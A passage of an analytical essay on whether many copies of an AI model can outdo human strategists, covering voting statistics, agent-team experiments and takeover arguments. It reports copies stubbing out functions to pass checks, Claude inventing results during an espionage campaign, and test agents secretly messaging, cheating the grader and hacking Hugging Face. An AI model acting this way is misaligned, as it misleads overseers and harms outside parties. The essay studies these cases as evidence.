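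The curve may also have a different shape from the one Barak and Edelman describe. A reader commenting on the forum copy of their essay, *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*, agrees that events become less predictable further ahead. But the reader argues that making the best possible prediction probably keeps getting harder, because even a chaotic system has some structure that only a skilled observer will notice. On this view, extra intelligence helps most at middling horizons, because everyone predicts well over very short ones and nobody can over very long ones.

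#### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take a cognitive test when they enlisted for military service. They took the average scores for several occupations from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average is from the average man's score, along with the group's annual earnings in Swedish kronor.

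| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

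Leaders of companies and governments make the decisions with the longest horizons, yet they score lower on cognitive tests than doctors, whose decisions mostly have shorter horizons. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They think companies are unlikely to be hiring the wrong people, given how much leaders are paid.

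The test could not have shown that leaders were in the top 0.1%, because it can't separate that group from the rest of the top few percent. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group in which everyone got the top score would average only two standard deviations above the mean. The scores can still show that leaders are not all near the top of the scale.

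A second problem is that companies and voters choose leaders for several traits at once. Suppose a company hires only from the top 5% of people on the sum of three equally important and unrelated traits. They would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only about 1.2 on each trait. Intelligence could therefore matter as much as any other trait and still look unremarkable. A separate study of Swedish chief executives fits this pattern. Top executives ranked in the highest 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, other personal qualities and height, but one of the researchers told Science Norway that the executives were no "cognitive elite".

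Dal Bó and colleagues also interpret their data differently. They found that politicians were on average smarter and better leaders than the people they represented, and even than their siblings. The selection grew stronger at each step from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Based on all their measures of ability, including the army's rating of leadership potential, they judged mayors and members of parliament to be as strongly selected as people in elite occupations. The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with company size, which suggests that cognitive skill matters at the top.

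It is also unclear which jobs have long horizons. One commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay noted that scientists may pursue a line of research for decades, while many executives worry about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. Even a perfect record of how test scores relate to human leadership would cover only the range of human ability, so it couldn't show what a much more capable mind would gain.

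The Swedish evidence therefore gives little support to the general claim. The argument from unpredictability is stronger, particularly for plans that depend on the reactions of many people over several years. Barak and Edelman add that it is hard to train an AI to carry out such plans, because few attempts produce a useful signal if it learns only from the final result. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through a thousand steps. This is a weaker obstacle for models that learned from text, since they can apply general reasoning to a long-term question without having practiced long plans. That is a reason to expect them to be competent at long-term planning, but little reason to expect them to be brilliant at it.

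### What follows if strategy stops improving near human level

Barak and Edelman offer their claim as a reason to doubt that AI could take control of the world. If they are right, no AI will win by devising plans too deep for people to understand. They also expect people to have their own AI systems, so that both sides would have whatever advantages remain.

But the same claim removes one objection to the substitution argument. If even the best possible long-term strategy is only slightly better than a good professional's, an AI that matches a professional is nearly as good a strategist as possible. Its opponents couldn't protect themselves by finding a better strategist, so other advantages, such as speed, numbers, money or engineering skill, would decide the contest.

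Saturation also limits what speed can add. If more skill stops improving predictions at long horizons, so does the extra thinking an AI might do while waiting for results. Deciding more often still helps because it shortens the horizon. A ship's captain can't predict the waves an hour ahead but can hold a course by correcting it every few seconds. An AI that sees the results of each action and adjusts within minutes needs to predict only a few minutes ahead, where skill still helps. It loses this advantage when results take months to arrive.

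An AI could also compete where it is strongest. Another comment under *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argues that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning would make simple short-term plans, such as using its engineering skill to take over as many computers as possible. The same reasoning applies to an AI with ordinary strategic judgment and superhuman programming skill. Its opponents might still have time to respond, since taking over computers would not by itself give it control of the institutions that own them.

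If skill beyond human level keeps improving results, ordinary judgment becomes a handicap, and thinking longer might make up for only part of it. According to the first commenter, the handicap would be greatest over medium time spans. An election campaign or a year-long price war would give a better strategist more chances to exploit an AI's mistakes than an overnight cyberattack or a decades-long rivalry whose course nobody can foresee.

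## Do many copies of one model judge better than a single copy?

An AI with ordinary judgment can also use its computing power to put the same question to many copies of itself and combine their answers. This is the pooling in the fifth premise of the substitution argument, and it could lead to better decisions than a single copy would make.

### How independent judges improve on one another

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known result about group judgment in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury chooses between two verdicts, votes independently and is right with probability p. For an odd number of members N, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

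C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

over every k greater than N/2, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right. If each member is right 60% of the time, a jury of 3 is right 65% of the time, a jury of 11 about 75% and a jury of 101 about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Averaging does something similar for numerical estimates. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that visitors to a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their guesses varied widely but the median was within 0.8% of the true weight. If people's errors are independent and have no common direction, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of people. The average of a hundred guesses is then typically ten times as accurate as a single guess.

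Both results require that one person's mistake doesn't make another person's more likely. Copies of a model fail this test.

### The effective number of copies

Copies of a model given the same question and information draw their answers from the same probability distribution. Some mistakes come from the random draw and differ from copy to copy. Others come from the weights, which every copy shares, so copies tend to answer the same questions incorrectly.

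Let r be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each copy's error has variance σ², the error of the average of N copies has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent judges would have an error with variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of copies:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

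As N grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from the same neighborhood, who tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 5 copies | 30 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.53 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
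| 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The last three correlations are the lowest, average and highest measured in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which tested small open models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A million copies are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges at a correlation of 0.53, and to about one at 0.97. Even at 0.1, far below any correlation in the study, they would be equivalent to only ten independent judges.

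The formula applies strictly to averages. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove a related limit for votes between a right and a wrong answer. Voting can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), where p is now one copy's average accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time and r is 0.78, it could gain at most about 11 percentage points, however many copies vote. In their tests, the actual gains were about 11% to 21% of the limit.

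### The error that every copy shares

Suppose an operator asks a thousand copies how many months a rival company could survive a price war. Their answers scatter around 18 months with a standard deviation of 4, and the true answer is 8. The average will be very close to 18, so it will be wrong by about ten months. That error is shared bias, the part of the error that is the same in every copy.

If b is the shared bias and s the standard deviation of the random part, the expected squared error of the average of N copies is

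b² + s²/N.

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. In the price-war example, the squared error falls from 116 for one copy to almost exactly 100 for a thousand. The typical error (the square root) falls by about 7%, from 10.8 months to 10.

The measured results are close to this example. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. They analyzed ten of the models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Pooling the estimates of five copies cut the typical error by about 6%, and pooling 30 cut it by about 7%. Some of the benchmark's official answers are implausible, but the pattern was the same when the researchers left out the 144 most suspicious problems.

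A newer study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), found even less benefit. It collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The median correlation between copies' errors was 0.906, and teams of 30 cut the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each problem, the cut would have been 74% to 79%. The two studies used different prompts and capped extreme errors at different points, so the 6% and 1.7% reductions are not directly comparable, but both are small.

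All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at roughly two million. This pattern explained a median of only 17% of the shared error, so most of that error was specific to each problem.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within teams of five fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. In a second set of runs, copies that reread only their own earlier answers improved at least as much as copies that read their teammates'. A bug showed some copies the wrong numbers from their teammates, but the result held when the researchers excluded those teams.

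Discussion therefore made the copies agree without making them more accurate. When a thousand copies recommend the same plan, the operator mostly learns that the model recommends it consistently, so their agreement is not the strong evidence that agreement among a thousand advisers from different countries and professions would be.

### What a vote converges to

When copies vote, a large enough group will choose the answer the model gives most often. Zhang and colleagues got the same effect from a single chess model by setting its temperature near zero, so for a short answer given without reasoning, one copy can produce the same result as a very large vote. Voting removes scattered mistakes but makes a mistake almost certain when the model's most common answer is wrong, and these two effects can nearly cancel.

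They did nearly cancel in the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič. On five sets of questions, going from 2 copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. The researchers predicted the vote's accuracy from how often each model gave each answer, and were off by half a point on average. They also tried making one model's answers more random, but this didn't help because most of the added variety was in wrong answers.

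In the same study, extra thinking helped much more than extra copies. On grade-school mathematics, a single copy that could write five times as much gained 12.4 points, while a vote of 30 copies gained almost nothing.

### Would frontier models gain more?

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models, and in most cases they asked for the answer before the explanation. Leading models usually reason at length before answering, which probably lowers the correlation between copies. Two of the 13 models tested reasoned first regardless of the prompt. Their average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest. A vote of 30 copies beat a single copy by 7.2 points for one of these two models and 2.8 points for the other, while no other model gained more than one point.

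*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation from earlier work for why voting corrects some errors and not others. Slips in reasoning vary from one attempt to the next, so the wrong answers scatter and the right one wins the vote. Gaps in knowledge produce the same mistake every time, so voting doesn't correct them. The paper cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which voting over several lines of reasoning raised a model's score on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 points. It also cites evidence that voting adds less as a model's single attempts improve.

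Strategic questions involve both kinds of mistake. One copy might miscalculate how long supplies will last, and a vote would probably catch that. But if no text in the model's training explained how a certain ministry really makes decisions, every copy will lack the same knowledge. The fashionable advice in the trendslop study looks like another shared habit, which a vote would confirm.

Pooling the judgments of several copies may help more on long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in *CEO-Bench* varied widely between runs with identical starts, so having several copies vote on each major decision might avoid some of its bankruptcies. None of these studies tested such voting or measured the correlation between copies of a leading model on strategic questions.

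### Models from different developers

An operator could mix models from several developers in the hope that they make different mistakes, but their mistakes differ less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%.

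Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. If that trend continues, the most accurate models will gain the least from being combined in a committee.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models scored 0.843, which was better than the average model (about 0.75) but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905 alone. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote gave the weakest models as much weight as the strongest, so a weighted vote might have done better.

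Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, estimated that 17 models that answer questions about images were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Five of the 17 came from one family. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 points, but it changed overall accuracy little, and one version of the method lowered overall accuracy on one of the three benchmarks.

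Better ways of combining answers can't remove the limit entirely. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for true-or-false questions on which every model is wrong equally often, with probability e. In their setup, each model has a hidden score on each question, partly its own and partly common to all the models, and it answers wrongly when the score is too low. If ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, then even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate stays at

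Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the share of questions so hard that most of the models get them wrong. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. With ρ at 0.5, the error rate never falls below about 12%, and with ρ at 0.8 it never falls below about 17%. (The correlation between hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation r between the errors themselves.)

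On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated ρ at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers and 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same developer. Their best combination on these questions used five models from at least four developers and was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for the best single model. The result was similar in the Kickstarter tournament, where combinations of models did not beat the best single model.

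Forecasting is closer to strategy than exam questions are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including some from the leading developers, for probabilities on 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold, all of which resolved after every model's training data ended. The plain average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula that used older questions to weight the models scored 0.241, better than any single model but only slightly better than always answering 50%.

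That formula relied on differences between models. Its weights depended more on how unusual a model's errors were than on how accurate it was, and nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the final forecast. Copies of a single model don't differ in this way. Douven's models answered briefly and without searching the Internet, which helps explain why they did so much worse than the forecasting agents that have caught up with skilled people.

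### When one good answer is enough

Critics who point to correlated errors usually assume that the group has to average or vote. Sometimes it only needs one member to find the answer, as long as someone can recognize it. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed 99.3% of the time. Repeated attempts help an attacker break into a computer network in this way because a password or a piece of attack code either works or doesn't. Failed attempts do the attacker little harm if nobody notices them.

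Correlation also limits the chance that at least one copy is right, though less severely. Extra copies don't help if the model never gives the right answer. On grade-school mathematics, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that one copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time. On the Fermi problems, with more copies, the chance that at least one estimate fell within a factor of ten of the official answer rose from 32% to 57%, but averaging was no way to pick out the good estimate.

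Such figures can exaggerate what a group knows, because a correct answer is of little use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one of their 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. But each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

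Strategy is a hard case because good answers are difficult to recognize before the results arrive, and asking more copies to pick the best plan brings back their shared bias. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model to grade the others. It marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

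Most copies may reject a plan that would surprise an opponent. Even if one copy in a thousand proposed something that looked as unlikely to succeed as the Wright brothers' project, the others would probably vote against it.

Parts of a plan are easier to check than the plan as a whole. Copies can confirm that the budget adds up, that a treaty permits a blockade, or that a port doesn't freeze in winter. They may therefore be more useful for finding faults in a plan than for choosing between plans, because if one copy notices that the port freezes, the others can look it up. But a thousand copies will also raise many plausible objections that don't matter, and they all rely on the same judgment to decide which ones do.

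### Different roles and different information

Operators can prompt each copy differently. One copy could argue for a plan, another against it, and a third could play the rival. In their newer study, Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a simple version of this by giving each member of a five-model team its own method for breaking a problem into parts. The error fell by 4.6%, but this could be luck, because the result was not significant after they corrected for having tested six variations.

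Mixing different models helped more, though the amount varied. In the earlier study, a group of five small models from different developers had 26% less error on the Fermi problems than its average member, and it beat its best member. In the newer study, a mix of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model, but it didn't reliably beat a team of copies of its best member. None of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than copies of the single most accurate model.

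Giving copies different information is more promising, because a copy with new facts can correct an error that all the others make. If one copy reads a rival's shipping records and another reads its court filings, they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič list looking up facts for each question as an approach they haven't tested.

The correlation would have to fall a long way, though. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1.1 independent judges to 2, and reaching ten requires an r of 0.1. A single copy could also get the benefit of the information without a vote if it were given all the facts first. Copies that gather facts separately are dividing up the research, so much of their advantage comes from doing more work.

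### Do human groups do any better?

Human advisers also share errors. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1986 that economic forecasters' errors were positively correlated, which limited the benefit of averaging their forecasts. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people who saw one another's estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate, much like the copies that discussed their answers.

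Committee members can also keep their doubts to themselves. President Kennedy's advisers let the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba go ahead in 1961, and it failed within days. Arthur Schlesinger, who had opposed it in private, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

The substitution argument only needs the copies to judge about as well as the people they face. If ten officials have errors with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.8 independent judges by the formula, and a million copies with a correlation of 0.53 are worth 1.9. If each official judges no better than a copy, neither group gains much advantage over the other from its size.

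A larger and more varied human group may do better. Douven compared the models' forecasts with the market's price at about the time each model's training data ended, so that neither had later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's, and most were about twice as high. But he also describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

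#### Two chess games against the world

Two public chess games have tested whether a large group can match one much stronger player. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played over the Internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew a similar game against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com.

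Almost none of these people could have managed that alone, so the group played far above its average member. But in 1999 most voters followed the recommendations of one strong young player, Irina Krush, for much of the game, so the vote wasn't canceling random errors among thousands of equals. Krush drew on the analysis of other experts, and anyone could test her suggestions on a board. The voters also had a day for each move, which gave them extra time as well as numbers. By 2025, ordinary phones could run chess programs that play better than any person, and some of the voters may have used them.

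Copies of a model would have no stronger member like Krush to follow. A vote among them would remove the occasional blunder without adding new ideas. Two games, one lost and one drawn, are too few to show how far numbers can make up for skill, even among people.

### One flaw in every copy

Shared errors matter more when an opponent is looking for them. A mistake that a model makes once in a million ordinary situations hardly affects its average score, but an opponent who discovers that situation can keep recreating it, and every copy will make the same mistake. In a human organization, a trick that fools one official may not fool the next.

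Go provides the clearest example. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. Their program was otherwise a poor player, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into a type of position that it misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked on Go programs from other developers. A vote among a thousand copies of KataGo would have made little difference, since they would all have misjudged the position.

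An opponent can look for such flaws in a language model by running the same model, if it is on sale or its weights are public. An AI can protect itself by choosing randomly among several good moves, keeping its instructions secret or using a model that nobody else has. Shared weights also make repairs quicker, because a developer can correct a flaw in every copy at once, while an army has to retrain its officers one by one. This helps only if the developer notices the flaw in time and the repair works. Researchers later tried to train the weakness out of Go programs, but new attacks still beat the programs.

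## What do copies gain by dividing work and acting together?

Copies that vote on the same question mostly repeat one another's mistakes. When copies divide up a job, each works on a different piece, so the operator gains even if they all think alike. The fifth premise of the substitution argument requires this teamwork as well as pooling, and how well copies work together depends largely on the type of work.

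### Which work splits well

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the result depends on the members, and Fortuna and Bertalanič apply his scheme to teams of language models. In an additive task, such as picking apples, the result is the sum of what everyone does. In a disjunctive task, such as searching for a lost key, one member's success is enough if the group recognizes it. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, every member has to succeed.

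Extra members help with additive tasks, where contributions add up, and disjunctive tasks, where one member's success is enough, but they can hurt in conjunctive tasks, where every member must succeed. If a plan has 20 parts and each independently has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. If copies can test each part separately and make up to three independent attempts at it, that rises to more than 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of one model often fail at the same part for the same reason. Even so, a large team can finish a job with thousands of parts only if it can test them one by one.

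Most jobs also include some work that nobody can divide, and every extra worker adds some coordination. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 98 of those hours can be split up but 2 can't. Suppose each additional copy also adds 36 seconds to everyone's work, because everyone has to read about what it is doing.

| Copies | Hours to finish, no coordination cost | Hours to finish, with coordination cost |
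|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 12.1 |

About 100 copies finish soonest. A thousand take slightly longer than ten, because they spend most of their time keeping up with one another.

Some parts of strategic work are easier to divide than others. A government preparing for trade talks has to read thousands of pages of tariff schedules, estimate the effect on each industry and find out what each member of the other delegation wants. A hundred copies could share this work and check much of it against documents. Deciding what to concede, and in what order, is much harder to divide. A concession on steel changes how much a concession on cars is worth, so two copies that settle these separately could each decide sensibly and still produce a bad deal. The decision is also harder to check, because nobody can test it until the other side responds.

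Some contests consist of many small ones. A company with shops in 500 towns usually keeps its best strategist at headquarters and leaves the towns to managers of varying ability. Copies of an AI could give every town a competent strategist that works on nothing else. The number of copies would substitute for greater strategic skill, because the company would do better in every town without any decision requiring more than professional judgment. The advantage would shrink if rivals in different towns shared what they learned, since a weakness they found in one copy would exist in all 500.

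### What experiments on agent teams have found

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first posted in December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and elsewhere compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions such as those about revenue and costs, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step uses up materials that later steps may need, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

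The planning test is closer to strategy, because each decision limits the next. Every message between agents also uses tokens that a single agent could have spent on the problem. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately without checking one another amplified errors about 17-fold, while a central coordinator kept this to about fourfold. Once a single agent could do roughly 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to help little or make the results worse.

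Those tests used models from 2025, and their equal budgets make them stricter than the substitution argument requires, because an operator with spare hardware can give each new copy its own full budget. Anthropic did something like this with a research system it described in June 2025, in which one agent directed several others searching for information in parallel. The system scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-search test, token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance, so the team's advantage probably came mostly from reading more and little from insights the agents produced together.

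Fortuna and Bertalanič also found little benefit from adding teammates beyond the first. They let small models revise their answers to grade-school mathematics problems after seeing what their teammates had written. Accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points with one teammate and by 26.6 with 29. They suspect that much of the gain came from letting each model reason before it settled on an answer. They also cite two other studies from 2026, one in which teams of identical models stopped improving as they grew and another in which teams of language models did worse than their best member.

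How a job is divided can matter more than how many copies work on it. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. Then Carlini asked them to compile the Linux operating system, which was in effect one large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The copies had not found a way to divide this task, but they made progress again after Carlini had an existing compiler handle most of the files in each attempt, so that each copy could look for faults in a different part.

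### Translating Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes a job that split unusually well among copies of Claude. In May 2026, the copies translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun, whereas Rust catches many such mistakes automatically.

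Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for all the copies. After a trial on three files, he set the copies to work on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, most of which repeated the same loop. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw the code without the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept its assumptions. At the busiest point, 64 copies together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

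At first none of the new code worked. Checking it produced about 16,000 errors, which gave the copies a long list of small, mostly separate jobs. Bun also already had tests that make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Two days after the first full run of these tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

The copies coordinated badly until Sumner intervened. About two minutes into the first full run, they began undoing one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. The run then worked but was too slow, so he sped it up by splitting the job among four separate working folders with 16 copies in each. Later, when he asked them to get the code past its error checks, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation,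 and within hours the placeholders stopped appearing.

By the end, the new version passed every test on every type of computer that Bun supports. Sumner later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. He has an interest in the project's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool in July 2026 and concluded that it was running the Rust version.

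The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If all 64 copies had run without a break for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year, which is about 6,000 hours of work. The copies may therefore have needed more hours than people would have, but they finished about 33 times faster because so many could work at once, day and night.

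Sumner himself made the strategic decisions, which were to switch languages, translate everything at once instead of gradually, and keep the program's design. He calls the rest "tactics". The copies also had a working program to imitate and a reliable test for nearly every part, and somebody planning a trade negotiation has neither. The project is good evidence that many copies can replace a large staff once somebody has chosen the goal and found a way to check the work, but it provides little evidence about whether the copies could have chosen the goal.

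### Why copies might coordinate better than people

Human groups waste a lot of effort. Around the end of the 19th century, the French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope and found that eight people pulling together produced about half the total force they produced when pulling separately. Later experiments traced the loss partly to poor timing and partly to people trying less hard when others were pulling too.

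Copies of a model have several advantages over a human team. Because they learned the same things, they can often understand one another from a few words. An operator can also duplicate an agent's memory along with its weights, as Genewein and colleagues point out. After one copy has spent a week studying a ministry, the operator can make a hundred copies that all remember what it learned. A hundred people would each need a briefing, and some would not pay attention.

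Genewein and colleagues also expect easier communication to change how organizations work. A human chief executive can talk with only a small number of people, so large companies need layers of managers, who lose some information when they summarize what they hear. An AI in charge could exchange messages with every employee directly, and might not need those layers. Copies would still have to read the messages they receive. If every member of a group of 1,200 sent one message to everyone else, each would have 1,199 to read.

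Copies might also share aims, which would spare them departmental rivalry and managers who protect their own careers, but this advantage is the least certain. A copy's aims depend on its instructions as well as its weights, so two copies that negotiate for rival companies will work against each other. Similar minds are also easier to mislead all at once. Genewein and colleagues list cascades of persuasion, in which one agent's false belief spreads through the rest, among the unsolved problems in designing groups of agents.

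Sharing everything may also remove diversity, one of the main benefits of working in a group. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and diversity. Parallel work overcomes the limits on what one person can do, and specialists with different knowledge can achieve things that a group of similar people can't. They leave open how much of the benefit of diversity copies can get from different prompts, and add that specialization among today's agents is often superficial, so the gains often come from working in parallel.

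This matters for strategy because carrying out a plan mostly requires parallel work, while devising a better plan than any member could alone is the kind of gain that diversity produces. If copies turn out to gain little from combining their ideas, a million of them could carry out a plan extremely thoroughly, but the plan would be no better than one a professional could devise.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

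In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second.

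Breaking into separate organizations is an additive task because progress against one doesn't depend on progress against another. A few people with enough copies can therefore attempt many intrusions at once. The AI could also quickly see whether most of its actions had worked, as the programmers' copies could by running their tests.

Claude made many mistakes, though. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An error in one report might waste only an hour, but a plan that relies on several such reports could fail entirely.

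The campaign is weak evidence that many copies can replace strategic skill, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps, including what data to take. It is better evidence that copies can replace junior staff, although Anthropic didn't compare the results with what the same hackers would have managed without AI. Anthropic was also investigating the misuse of its own product, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for others to verify the account.

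### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this or was directing them, so the incident shows more about how copies organize themselves. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

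OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of its tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

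#### What the agents wanted

To pass the test, agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they found a method of producing the correct answer to any task. They held back from using it because the test's published description led them to believe that the program grading them would also read the record of their work and reject correct answers reached by the wrong route. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

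From the evening of July 9 until the attack, the agents worked together mostly on fooling this imaginary check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal solutions. One of the leading agents also hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, though it recognized that this was unlikely. The break-in gave them little help with the grader.

The mistaken belief is a real example of shared error. Nearly all the agents had the same weights and relied on the same document, so more messages spread the belief instead of correcting it. Testing it would have been hard, since an agent stops running when it hands in its answer, and a wrong guess would have made it fail its task. But a good strategist would have made checking the belief the top priority, because everything else depended on it. The agents tried to learn how the grader worked but still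 spent days on schemes that took the belief for granted.

#### How united they were

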